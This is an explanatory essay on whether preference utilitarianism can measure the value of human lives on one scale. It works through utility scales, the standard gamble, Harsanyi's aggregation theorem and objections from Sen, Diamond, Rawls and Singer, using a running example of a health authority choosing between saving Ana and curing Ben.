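# Whether one number can measure the value of human lives under preference utilitarianism

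## The question and the terms it needs

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that what is good for people is the satisfaction of their preferences, and that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total satisfaction. It therefore puts every good and harm, including human lives, on a single scale. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether one number can measure the value of a life.

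A simple case helps to separate them. A health authority has money for one of two programmes. It can save Ana, who will otherwise die within weeks, or it can cure a number of other people of lasting pain. One of them, Ben, has pain that does not threaten his life but will last for the rest of it without the cure. A preference utilitarian would ask how strongly Ana prefers living to dying and how strongly Ben and the others prefer a life without pain, and compare the totals. If enough people are in Ben's position, their total is larger and the authority should pay for the cures.

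Real authorities face choices of this kind. *Priority setting in health care* describes how the US state of Oregon, in the early 1990s, ranked medical services by cost-effectiveness to decide which ones its public insurance for people on low incomes would cover. The state held 11 public hearings and 47 town meetings before drawing up the ranking, but it abandoned its first method after a public outcry over the result.

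### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It belongs to someone, concerns value rather than fact, and relates two things. "Ben prefers life without pain to life with it" reports a preference, while "Ben's pain is bad" does not. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by people's choices, without referring to their minds. Most philosophers instead think a preference is a judgement that explains the choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that it is a total judgement, which includes everything the person considers relevant. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022), however, argues that economics needs no explicit definition of this sort.

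A person's utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options they prefer. Formally, u(A) is at least as great as u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as much as B. The word "utility" comes from an older theory about pleasure, but here it means only the number.

Suppose Ben ranks full health above life in pain, and life in pain above death. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning it gives only the order of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example that averages are meaningless on an ordinal scale. An even chance of two options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while an even chance of two options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 leaves the order of the options unchanged,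 but it raises the second average to 5 and so reverses the comparison.

A cardinal scale also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between the items it ranks. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) distinguishes two kinds, interval scales and ratio scales. Fahrenheit temperature is an interval scale. Water boils 180 degrees above its freezing point, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero has no special meaning. Length is a ratio scale, with a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. The utilitarian sum requires at least the relative sizes of the gaps. If the authority knows only that Ben would rather be cured, it cannot tell whether his gain is a fifth of the distance between death and health or a thousandth of it.

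### From lotteries to a cardinal scale

Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. In the early 20th century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that no one could measure such a quantity accurately, and that social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences. In the 1930s, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued for removing cardinal utility, which also measures the size of the gaps in utility between outcomes, from economics. By then, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a way to work out the size of those gaps from preferences alone. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this approach standard in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

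Their device is the lottery, an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. Take someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Offer this person either a cup of coffee or a glass that will contain tea or milk, with an even chance of each. Anyone who picks the coffee has shown that the step from milk up to coffee is larger than the step from coffee up to tea. Varying the probabilities turns this rough comparison into a measurement. For Ben it goes as follows:

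1. Give death the number 0 and full health the number 1.
2. Offer Ben a choice between ten years of life in pain, for certain, and a treatment that brings ten years of full health with probability p and a quick, painless death otherwise.
3. Vary p until Ben is indifferent. Suppose this happens at p = 0.8.
4. The treatment is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Since Ben likes life in pain exactly as much, it also gets 0.8.

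The cure would therefore raise Ben from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2.

Health researchers call this procedure the "standard gamble". In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) used it with 302 members of the British public, who imagined living with seizures caused by a brain tumour. Each respondent worked through a table of choices in which the risk of death fell from 100% to 0% in steps of ten points. The average utilities ranged from 0.504, for one seizure a year without loss of awareness, to 0.337, for at least one seizure a week with impaired awareness. Ben's invented figure is closer to the average of 0.82 that *Valuation of scleroderma and psoriatic arthritis health states by the general public* reports for mild psoriatic arthritis, a painful joint disease. Respondents would on average have accepted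 an 18% risk of death to be rid of it, but their answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.24).

Step 4 contains an assumption, namely that Ben values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the lottery's expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify the assumption. Modern accounts state the conditions as four axioms, grouped a little differently from the original list:

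- Completeness: of any two options, Ben prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if Ben likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then he likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in Ben's ranking, there is some lottery between A and C that he likes exactly as much as B. No outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.
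- Independence: if Ben likes B at least as much as A, he also likes a lottery with some chance of B at least as much as one with the same chance of A, provided that the rest of the two lotteries is identical.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there are numbers for the outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

To see how the axioms apply, suppose a surgeon offers Ben an operation with a 50% chance of a complete cure, a 40% chance that the pain stays as it is and a 10% chance of death. Ben regards life in pain as exactly as good as an 80% chance of health and a 20% chance of death. By independence, he can replace the 40% chance of continued pain with that lottery. This adds 32 percentage points to his chance of health and 8 to his chance of death, so the operation is equivalent to an 82% chance of health and an 18%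 chance of death. Leaving the pain alone is equivalent to an 80% chance of health, so the operation is slightly better and Ben should accept it. The formula gives the same answer directly: 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.82.

Continuity guarantees that a figure such as 0.8 exists, which some people find hard to accept when one outcome is death. Many would deny that any chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had more doubts about completeness. They conceded that a person may be unable either to say which of two options is better or to call them equally desirable, and they thought that a theory without this axiom would need a many-dimensional utility instead of a single number.

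### The zero and the unit

The zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. We could multiply all of Ben's numbers by 100 and add 50, which would move death from 0 to 50, life in pain from 0.8 to 130 and full health from 1 to 150. The cure would then be worth 20 instead of 0.2, but it would still be a fifth of the distance from death to full health, and Ben would make the same choices among lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare utility to temperature as physicists understood it when they had thermometers but had not yet found absolute zero.

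This matters as soon as a second person is involved. Suppose that Ana will live in full health if the authority saves her, a gain of 1 on her own scale from 0 to 1. If everyone in the other group is like Ben, each cure counts for 0.2, so five cures equal her life and six outweigh it. But Ben's preferences fit equally well on a scale from 0 to 10, where a single cure counts for 2 and outweighs Ana's life. They also fit on a scale from 0 to 0.01, where it takes 500 cures to equal her life. Two people may rank all options alike and make the same choices among lotteries, while for one of them the options range from torment to a dream come true and for the other only from quite bad to bad. The lottery method does not determine whether everybody should have a scale from 0 to 1, so that requires a separate decision.

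### Preference utilitarianism and its five assumptions

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, held that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves. Preference utilitarians hold instead that it is good for people to have their preferences satisfied. Suppose a sedative would leave Ben drowsy and content, but Ben, who knows this, would rather stay alert and bear some pain. If the sedative gives him the better balance of pleasure over pain, he is better off with it on Bentham's view but worse off on the preference view. A preference is satisfied when what the person prefers is the case, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Ana's preference that her children do well is satisfied if they do well, even if she never hears of it. Few philosophers believe that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better, and most defenders of the theory count only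 some preferences, such as those that are well informed.

The claim that one number can settle the authority's choice combines five assumptions, and different critics reject different ones.

- *Preferences track a person's good.* The economist John Harsanyi called a version of this the "principle of preference autonomy". De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, rejects it and looks for a standard of well-being that does not depend on what people happen to want. Those who share this position can accept that Ben's 0.8 describes his preferences correctly and still deny that it shows how well his life is going.
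- *Each person can rank all of their options.* This is the completeness axiom, now read as a claim about real people and real goods. Philosophers who hold that some goods have no common measure, such as Joseph Raz, deny it.
- *The gaps between a person's options have a measurable size.* Hicks and Allen wanted economics to do without this assumption. Some philosophers also reject it for certain values, which they think people can put in order but not measure in a common unit.
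- *The gaps of different people are comparable.* Sceptics about interpersonal comparison deny this, and they can do so while accepting everything that the lottery method establishes about Ana and Ben separately.
- *The right way to combine the gaps is to add them.* Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument for a sum. Opponents of aggregation reply that many small benefits to different people do not build up into something that outweighs a life. *Double Threshold Prioritarianism* gives the example of curing one person of a deadly cancer or 40 million people of a half-hour headache. John Rawls's objection, in Chang's summary, is that a benefit to one person cannot compensate another for a hardship.

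Some of the assumptions depend on others. Gaps can be measured on a single scale only if the ranking is complete, and they can be added only if they are comparable. But a complete ranking does not require comparable gaps, and neither requires addition, so a critic of addition can accept the other four assumptions.

Some people who defend using numbers in public policy see those numbers as a tool for a government that has a limited budget and owes its citizens consistent decisions. They can treat all five assumptions as working conventions without believing that any is strictly true, so their position does not fit neatly on the list.

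### Incommensurable, incomparable and hard to compare

Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in conflicting ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. It calls them incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only such relations, the two definitions cover the same cases. If there is a fourth relation, such as the one Ruth Chang calls parity, two options related in that way are incommensurable but not incomparable.

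Chang herself uses "incommensurable" for something weaker, the lack of a cardinal scale on which to measure both values. Options that are incommensurable in this sense may still be comparable, since one can be better than the other without being better by any definite amount. For example, the authority might judge that saving Ana is better than curing Ben alone but have no idea what "five times better" would mean.

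Both failures differ from not knowing which option is better. If the authority cannot decide between Ana and the cures because it does not know how severe the pain is or how long Ana would live, one option may still be better, and further inquiry could show which. If the options are incommensurable in the Encyclopedia's sense, the authority could know every relevant fact and still find that neither option is better and that they are not equal. Some philosophers think that many alleged cases of incommensurability are instead due to vague language. On this view, "better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

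A fixed priority is also not a case of incommensurability under this definition. Someone who believes that Ana's life outranks any number of cures has compared the two programmes and put one of them first. The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation "trumping" and counts it as a kind of incommensurability, but it leaves the ranking complete. Someone who holds this belief rejects the sum, because the sum would favour the cures if enough people were in Ben's position.

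## The utilitarian case for adding preferences into one sum

Bentham told his readers to add up an act's effects on everyone concerned, but gave no reason for adding them rather than combining them in some other way. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds little more justification in John Stuart Mill, who argued that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to everyone together.

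In two papers, published in 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi argued for adding preferences together without assuming a sum from the start. He asked what follows if individuals, and the person who judges on behalf of them all, are consistent in the face of risk, and if only individuals' preferences count. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) rebuild his proofs with very little mathematics. They think his work may be the twentieth century's most important contribution to ethics.

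### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over outcomes. Each person ranks the lotteries by preference. There is also a social ranking, which orders the same lotteries from better to worse overall. It need not belong to a government, since Harsanyi had in mind any individual who judges from a moral point of view. The theorem has three conditions:

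- Each person's preferences satisfy the four lottery axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence).
- The social ranking satisfies them too.
- The Pareto principle holds. If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, it is at least as good, and if someone also strictly prefers it, it is better.

Now take any utility functions u₁, u₂, …, uₙ that the lottery method yields for the n people. If the conditions hold, there are positive weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ such that one lottery is better than another exactly when it has the higher expected value of

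W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Social value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the social ranking is incomplete, no single sum can represent it.

Harsanyi's original Pareto condition covered only the case where everyone is indifferent between two options, which allows some weights to be zero or negative. In a footnote, he suggested the stronger version, which makes every weight positive. For Harsanyi, the principle expressed a kind of individualism that leaves no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural ...".

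### Why the conditions lead to a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people dividing fruit also works for Ana and Ben. We assume that each cares only about their own fate, and that the authority could in principle help both, only Ana, only Ben or neither. We set the social value of helping neither at 0.

1. Compare two ways of using a coin. In the joint toss, the authority helps both people on heads and neither on tails. In the split toss, it helps only Ana on heads and only Ben on tails.
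2. Under either toss Ana has an even chance of survival and Ben has an even chance of a cure. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good.
3. Because the social ranking obeys the lottery axioms, the value of a toss is the average of its two outcomes. The joint toss is worth half the value of helping both. The split toss is worth half the value of helping Ana plus half the value of helping Ben. Since the tosses are equally good, helping both is worth exactly as much as helping Ana plus helping Ben.
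4. Suppose a cheaper drug would leave Ana alive but disabled, and that she likes this prospect as much as a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. Ben is indifferent, because the choice does not affect him. By the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall, so giving her the drug is worth 70% of saving her completely. The social value of any benefit to Ana is thus proportional to her own utility, and the same reasoning applies to Ben.

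Steps 3 and 4 together make social value a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities, and the argument extends to any number of people. The addition comes from the lottery axioms, since expected utility is already a sum of the utilities of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Pareto principle makes utilities add across people too, because it counts two lotteries as equally good if they give each person the same chances, whether the two people receive their outcomes together or separately.

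Step 3 relies on an outcome in which the authority helps both people, although its budget rules this out. Harsanyi needed to assume that different people's outcomes can be combined freely, but he stated this explicitly only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless, because ethical theory can consider cases that are merely possible. Mathematicians have proved the theorem without it, though the weights may then not be unique.

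### Three programmes for two people

Suppose the authority can afford one of three programmes. It can save Ana completely, cure Ben completely, or buy older treatments for both, which would leave Ana alive but disabled and relieve most of Ben's pain. On their own scales from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), Ana rates life with the disability at 0.7 and Ben rates life with the milder pain at 0.95. Ana's weight is 1 throughout the table.

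| Programme | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total if Ben's weight is 1 | Total if Ben's weight is 3 | Total if Ben's weight is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 17 |
| Older treatments for both | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 3.55 | 19.7 |
| Cure Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 |

Saving Ana has the largest total if Ben's weight is below 2, the older treatments do if it is between 2 and 14, and curing Ben does if it is above 14. Since any of the three can have the largest total, the conditions do not determine what the authority should do.

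They do exclude some rankings, however. No positive weights put the older treatments last. A coin toss between saving Ana and curing Ben would give Ana an expected utility of 0.5 and Ben 0.9, so both prefer the older treatments to the toss. By the Pareto principle, the treatments are therefore better than the toss. The toss cannot be worse than both programmes it might lead to, so the treatments must be better than at least one of them. A planner who ranked the older treatments last would break one of Harsanyi's conditions, even if the planner had never considered adding utilities.

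### The weights

A planner can rank the programmes without first choosing weights, because the ranking implies them. A planner who regards saving Ana and curing Ben as equally good has in effect given Ben a weight of 5, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. Harsanyi compared this to probability theory. People who choose consistently under uncertainty act as if they assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even when the evidence does not settle what that probability should be. Similarly, he argued, a consistent moral judge acts as if they had compared the strength of different people's preferences. The theorem does not determine how to weigh one person's preferences against another's correctly, which is a separate problem.

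d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, describe two further difficulties. The weights may not be unique. If Ana had a sister with exactly the same preferences among all the lotteries, a planner could shift weight from one sister to the other without changing the social ranking. To exclude such cases, one can require that for every person there is some pair of lotteries about which that person alone is not indifferent.

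The weights also depend on each person's scale, whose unit is arbitrary. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ben's weight of 5 becomes 0.5. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed. d'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which an outcome stays equally good if two people exchange utility levels. This condition assumes a common scale, on which 0.8 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben are the same level, so it gives a reason to treat people equally only once such a scale exists.

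### Choosing without knowing who one will be

A planner who gives Ana ten times Ben's weight because she is a friend can satisfy all the conditions of the aggregation theorem. Harsanyi's earlier argument, from 1953, excludes this favouritism by relying on what an observer would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. The observer would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, so if they became Ben, they would feel the same way about pain and risk as Ben does.

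The argument needs two principles besides the lottery axioms. The first is that one prospect is morally better than another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer in this position would prefer it. The second, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, is that whenever the observer considers being a particular person, the observer's preferences match that person's.

Suppose there are six people in Ben's position, and the observer adopts everyone's scale from 0 to 1 as it stands. If the authority saves Ana, the observer has a one in seven chance of a utility of 1 and a six in seven chance of 0.8, so the expected utility is 5.8/7, or about 0.83. If the authority pays for the cures, the observer has a one in seven chance of death and a six in seven chance of full health, so the expected utility is 6/7, or about 0.86. The observer therefore prefers the cures. With five people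 in Ben's position, the two programmes would tie, as they do when we add the utilities directly. For a fixed population, the average and the sum always give the same ranking.

*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi saw no need for a separate equality assumption, because he thought rational impersonal preferences already led to the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. But an equal chance of being each person does not give the observer a common scale. The observer must still compare being Ana in full health with being Ben in full health, and the principle of acceptance only covers comparisons within one person's life. If the observer judged the distance from death to health to be twice as great in Ben's place as in Ana's, each cure would count for 0.4, and three cures would outweigh Ana's life.

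Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, and reached a different conclusion. He did not allow the people behind the veil to use probabilities, and he had them judge each arrangement by its worst position. Under this "maximin" rule, the health authority would save Ana however many people were in Ben's position, because the worst position would then be living in pain rather than dying. Harsanyi's observer follows ordinary decision theory and will accept a small risk of being in Ana's position for a large enough chance of a cure. Rawls also objected that adding utilities ignores the separateness of persons, because no one lives all the lives that the observer averages.

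### Whether lottery utilities measure well-being

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, but Harsanyi added numbers that represent choices among lotteries, and Sen saw "no independent concept of individual utilities" in the result. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) distinguishes this point from a related one by the economist John Weymark, who argued that even expressing the social ranking as a sum is a matter of convention. We could represent Ana's and Ben's preferences by the squares of their lottery utilities, which preserve the order of all their options. We would then get the same social ranking by adding the square roots of the new numbers instead of the numbers themselves.

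Sen worries that well-being may be one of these other sets of numbers. Suppose that on an independent measure of how well a life goes, death is 0, full health is 1 and Ben's life in pain is 0.64. His lottery utility of 0.8 is then the square root of his well-being. Ana's numbers are the same on both scales, since 0 and 1 are their own square roots.

Suppose four people are in Ben's position. Each cure is worth 0.2 on the utility scale, so the four are worth 0.8 and the authority should save Ana. On the well-being scale, each is worth 0.36, so the four are worth 1.44 and the authority should pay for the cures instead. A planner who follows Harsanyi's sum, with equal weights for scales from 0 to 1, therefore does not maximise total well-being in this case.

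The planner instead gives extra weight to people who are worse off, a view known as prioritarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate it with two people who could have five units of well-being each, or ten and zero. Both divisions total ten, but the square roots add up to about 4.47 for the equal division and about 3.16 for the unequal one, so a planner who maximises the sum of square roots would choose the equal division.

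The gap between 0.64 and 0.8 reflects Ben's attitude to risk. He is indifferent between his life in pain, which has a well-being of 0.64, and a gamble with an 80% chance of full health, which has an expected well-being of 0.8. He is willing to give up 0.16 of expected well-being to avoid the risk of death. Sen objects that this caution reflects how Ben approaches gambles and may not show how much the pain harms him.

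Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem needs a further premise before it supports utilitarianism. They still think it is important because it connects two seemingly unrelated questions. If Harsanyi's conditions hold and everyone's well-being is treated impartially, risk neutrality about well-being leads to utilitarianism, and risk aversion leads to prioritarianism.

### Replies to Sen and Weymark

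Harsanyi rejected the objection that lottery utilities may not measure welfare. If the social ranking always follows a weighted sum of these utilities, he said, then refusing to call them "welfare" is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because the planner would still be acting as a utilitarian.

The example of Ben strengthens this reply. If a surgeon offers him an operation with a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death, a planner who maximises expected well-being on the independent scale will recommend it, because its expected well-being is 0.7 and that of his present life is 0.64. Ben would refuse, because the operation's expected utility to him is 0.7 and his present life is worth 0.8. Nobody else is affected, so the planner overrides the only preference at stake, which a preference utilitarian cannot easily accept. Sen's objection remains, however, because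 preference utilitarians can still ask whether the 0.8 measures the strength of Ben's preference for a cure or only his dislike of gambling with his life.

One can also argue that utility and well-being coincide by appealing to a principle the philosopher John Broome calls Bernoulli's Hypothesis. It holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as great. If this is true, utility is a straight-line function of well-being, so Ben's utility and well-being cannot diverge. Broome notes that the principle seems implausible at first, because it makes a gamble that would either double or destroy a person's well-being just as good as keeping what they have.

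Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence of risk neutrality. Together with impartiality, Harsanyi's conditions imply that the same function turns well-being into utility for everyone, so there is one correct attitude to risk for all people. If everyone must share an attitude, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. This defence is rather weak, because Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find it incredible that everyone must share one attitude to risk, and a critic could treat that implication as a reason to doubt Harsanyi's conditions.

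Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by imagining a classical utilitarian who has the independent measure of well-being he asks for and ranks outcomes without risk by its sum. They then assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while respecting the lottery axioms and the Pareto principle. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of lottery utilities. The sum of well-being and the weighted sum of utilities must therefore put all the riskless outcomes in the same order. When the outcomes are varied enough, this is possible only if each person's well-being is a straight-line function of their utility. The square-root example is ruled out because its two sums rank the outcomes differently in the case with four cures.

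The proof is valid, but it depends mainly on the assumption that the utilitarian can extend the ranking. Someone who believes that Ben's well-being is 0.64 will conclude that the classical utilitarian cannot extend it and, once risk is involved, must give up either the Pareto principle or one of the lottery axioms. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen, not to have shown that utilitarianism is true. Their result also does not determine the weights.

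Greaves questions whether Sen's independent measure exists. She asks the reader to imagine people moving cubic packages of various sizes. They can easily tell which of two packages is bigger. But they can't say whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to the side, the face or the volume. A cube with twice the volume has sides only about 1.26 times as long.

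Greaves thinks that talk of well-being before the 1940s was similarly indefinite. It determined which lives were better for the people living them, but left open several ways of measuring how much better. On this view, Harsanyi gave an indefinite word a precise meaning that earlier usage allowed, rather than confusing utility with some other definite quantity. He then showed that a weighted form of utilitarianism is true in that sense if his conditions hold. Greaves compares this with how physicists before Einstein used "mass" without distinguishing two quantities that relativity theory separates. She accepts that the theorem gives at most weighted utilitarianism, and describes her account of what the word meant as tentative.

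Her case depends partly on the alternatives being poor. One could count the smallest differences in happiness between two states, or measure the activity of whichever neurons turn out to produce happiness, but equal steps on such a scale might not matter equally to the person. Lottery utilities at least come from judgements about what is better and worse.

An independent scale is not hard to imagine, since some alternatives are closer to practice. Health economists use a "time trade-off", in which people judge how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period in poor health. If Ben regards ten years in pain as equal to 6.4 healthy years, this method gives his life in pain the value 0.64. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the method assumes the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years, which excludes the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who has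 already had many. They also describe a more general method, in which people compare changes directly. For example, they might judge whether going from pain to health is a smaller improvement than going from death to life in pain. This method assumes less about well-being, but it requires people to judge the size of such changes reliably.

The choice of scale decides whether four cures outweigh Ana's life. If Harsanyi's conditions are correct and the authority gives everyone's scale from 0 to 1 the same weight, it should use 0.8, whatever we decide to call well-being. A critic who thinks the authority should use 0.64 has to reject one of the conditions.

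### Fair lotteries and equal outcomes

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, rejects independence for the social ranking. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug, and Ana and another patient, Dan, will each die without it. They have equal claims, so giving the dose to Ana is as good as giving it to Dan. The hospital can give it to Ana or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

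The independence axiom implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as each of them, so the toss is no better than giving the dose to Ana. Many people would disagree, because the toss gives Dan a fair chance and the direct gift gives him none. Diamond's objection is that a social ranking may depend on how chances are distributed among people, which no individual ranking has to do. The example does not challenge the axiom as a rule for individuals, because Dan prefers the toss and Ana prefers the gift, and both are consistent.

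If a and d are Ana's and Dan's chances of survival, the simple formula a + d + ad ranks policies as Diamond wants. The gift scores 1 and the toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. A higher chance for either patient always raises the score, so the ranking respects the Pareto principle in this case. But it violates independence, so the proof that social value is a sum does not apply to it.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that social decisions must meet the same standards of rationality as individual ones. His impartial observer would have an even chance of receiving the dose under either policy, and so no reason to prefer the toss. He added that birth can count as a lottery that has already given each person an equal chance of being Ana or Dan, which would make another toss unnecessary. This is unlikely to satisfy Diamond's supporters, because the same reasoning would excuse a hospital that always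 favoured one patient.

Independence has a better argument in its favor. Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and Ana wins. It now faces the original choice between giving her the dose and tossing a coin, and if tossing was better before, it should apparently be better again. To stop tossing, the hospital must hold that Dan's past chance still counts. That is reasonable, but it makes "Dan dies after a fair toss" a different outcome from "Dan dies without a chance". Under this description, the toss leads to better outcomes than giving Ana the dose outright, and preferring it no longer violates independence.

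This defence also creates problems for Harsanyi's argument. Fairness can enter the sum through Dan's preferences if he wants a fair chance for its own sake, but if fairness matters even when nobody wants it, something other than preferences affects social value. The proof of the theorem relies on combining outcomes freely in lotteries, but an outcome that includes a fair toss cannot appear in a lottery where no toss took place.

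Critics who care about equality have a reason to reject the Pareto principle instead. Step 2 of the proof treats the joint toss and the split toss as equally good, because Ana and Ben have the same chances under both. But the joint toss helps both or neither, while the split toss helps only one. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the joint toss.

Harsanyi thought that people who find the sum insufficiently egalitarian should attack this condition rather than the lottery axioms. He warned that they would often be putting equality before humanitarian concern. If the joint toss offered each person a 49% chance of help and the split toss offered 50%, both Ana and Ben would prefer the split toss. An egalitarian who still chose the joint toss would worsen both people's prospects for the sake of an equal result.

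### An argument without probabilities

Harsanyi's third argument is based on a theorem Marcus Fleming published in 1952 and does not involve risk. It assumes a principle called separability instead. Under this principle, if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which outcome is better does not depend on anyone else's situation. For example, whether to help Ana or Ben should not depend on how Dan is doing.

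The method resembles measuring with a rod. We choose a small benefit to Ana as the unit and find an improvement in Ben's condition that is equally good. From there we find another equally good improvement, and continue until we have divided his whole range into steps. We divide Dan's range the same way, and use one of Ben's steps to mark off the rest of Ana's. Separability ensures that a step for one person has the same value whatever condition the others are in, so we can trade steps between people and count them. The outcome with more steps is better. The theorem requires at least three people, complete rankings and a continuity assumption.

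Diamond's example and doubts about the Pareto principle for lotteries do not affect this argument, so Harsanyi maintained that critics would have to defeat all three of his arguments to refute his case. But we constructed the steps to be equal in moral value, and they may still be unequal in well-being. A prioritarian who adds square roots of well-being satisfies separability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that we cannot exclude that view here by appealing to neutrality about risk, because the argument involves no risk. Egalitarians who care about the gaps between people can reject separability, because they think the value of curing Ben depends partly on how well everyone else is doing.

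## What a life is worth if only preferences count

Harsanyi's theorem starts from Ana's utilities and leaves open what determines how great a loss her death is. The philosopher Peter Singer gives the best-known answer from a preference utilitarian. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) argues that killing a person is wrong chiefly because it thwarts that person's preferences about the future.

Singer uses "person" to mean a rational being, of whatever species, that is aware of itself as having a past and a future. Such a being can want to graduate, to finish a book or simply to go on living. Killing it frustrates many of its most important preferences and often makes years of its effort pointless. A snail has no preferences about its future, and Singer thinks the same is true of newborn babies. He explains why killing such beings is wrong by appealing to the pleasure they would lose, which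 he admits goes beyond a theory based only on preferences.

Classical utilitarians have more trouble than preference utilitarians do in explaining why killing a person is especially bad. Death ends the victim's future pleasure, but the same is true for any animal with a pleasant life ahead of it. For classical utilitarians, the extra harm in killing a person comes indirectly, from the fear of other people who hear of it. On Singer's account, killing wrongs the victim by frustrating their wish to live. This wrong is serious, but the strong preferences of others can outweigh it. Ana's case concerns rescue rather than killing, but a utilitarian can also measure her loss by the preferences her death would frustrate.

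Ana will not be there to feel frustrated, but Singer replies that the wrong lies in thwarting her preference, whether or not anyone feels it. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist when it comes. A follower of his could object that death removes desires instead of frustrating them. Jeff McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* (1992), answers with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Some desires are conditional: they matter only if the person is going to be alive. Someone with an itch, for example, is just as content for it to vanish as to scratch it. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, give a person a reason to go on living. Ana's wish to see her daughter grow up is categorical, and a drug that erased the wish would be a poor substitute for seeing it come true. McMahan argues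 that if losing a categorical desire in this way is bad for someone who survives, it is also bad for someone who dies.

### What raises and lowers the number

Suppose Ana is tired and only slightly prefers living to dying, though she is not in pain and would enjoy the years ahead. Her death would then frustrate only a weak preference, and a few cures would outweigh it. A scale that runs from 0 to 1 for everyone doesn't show how weak her preference is, so a planner who wants its strength to count needs another way to compare it with Ben's.

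A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would give this Ana as much weight as anyone else with equally pleasant years ahead. The hedonist does worse with a patient who faces a miserable future but badly wants to live. Singer notes that hedonism may in some cases justify killing this patient against their will for their own sake. A preference utilitarian could justify it only if the preferences of others were strong enough.

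Singer also holds that killing a being is more wrong the more it has desires about the future and the more central those desires are to its life. He introduces the idea to compare animals that differ in self-awareness, but the reasoning applies equally to two human adults. Suppose Ana is halfway through training as an architect and plans to raise a family, while Dan, the other patient who needs the drug, lives contentedly from week to week. If their other preferences are alike, Ana's death is the greater loss on this view.

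However, Ana's plans count only if they are realistic. McMahan points out that death prevents someone from satisfying a desire only if they would otherwise have satisfied it. If Ana would have failed her exams anyway, her ambition adds nothing to what she loses by dying. An unpleasant consequence is that a patient who is too poor to carry out her plans has less to lose than a rich patient with the same plans.

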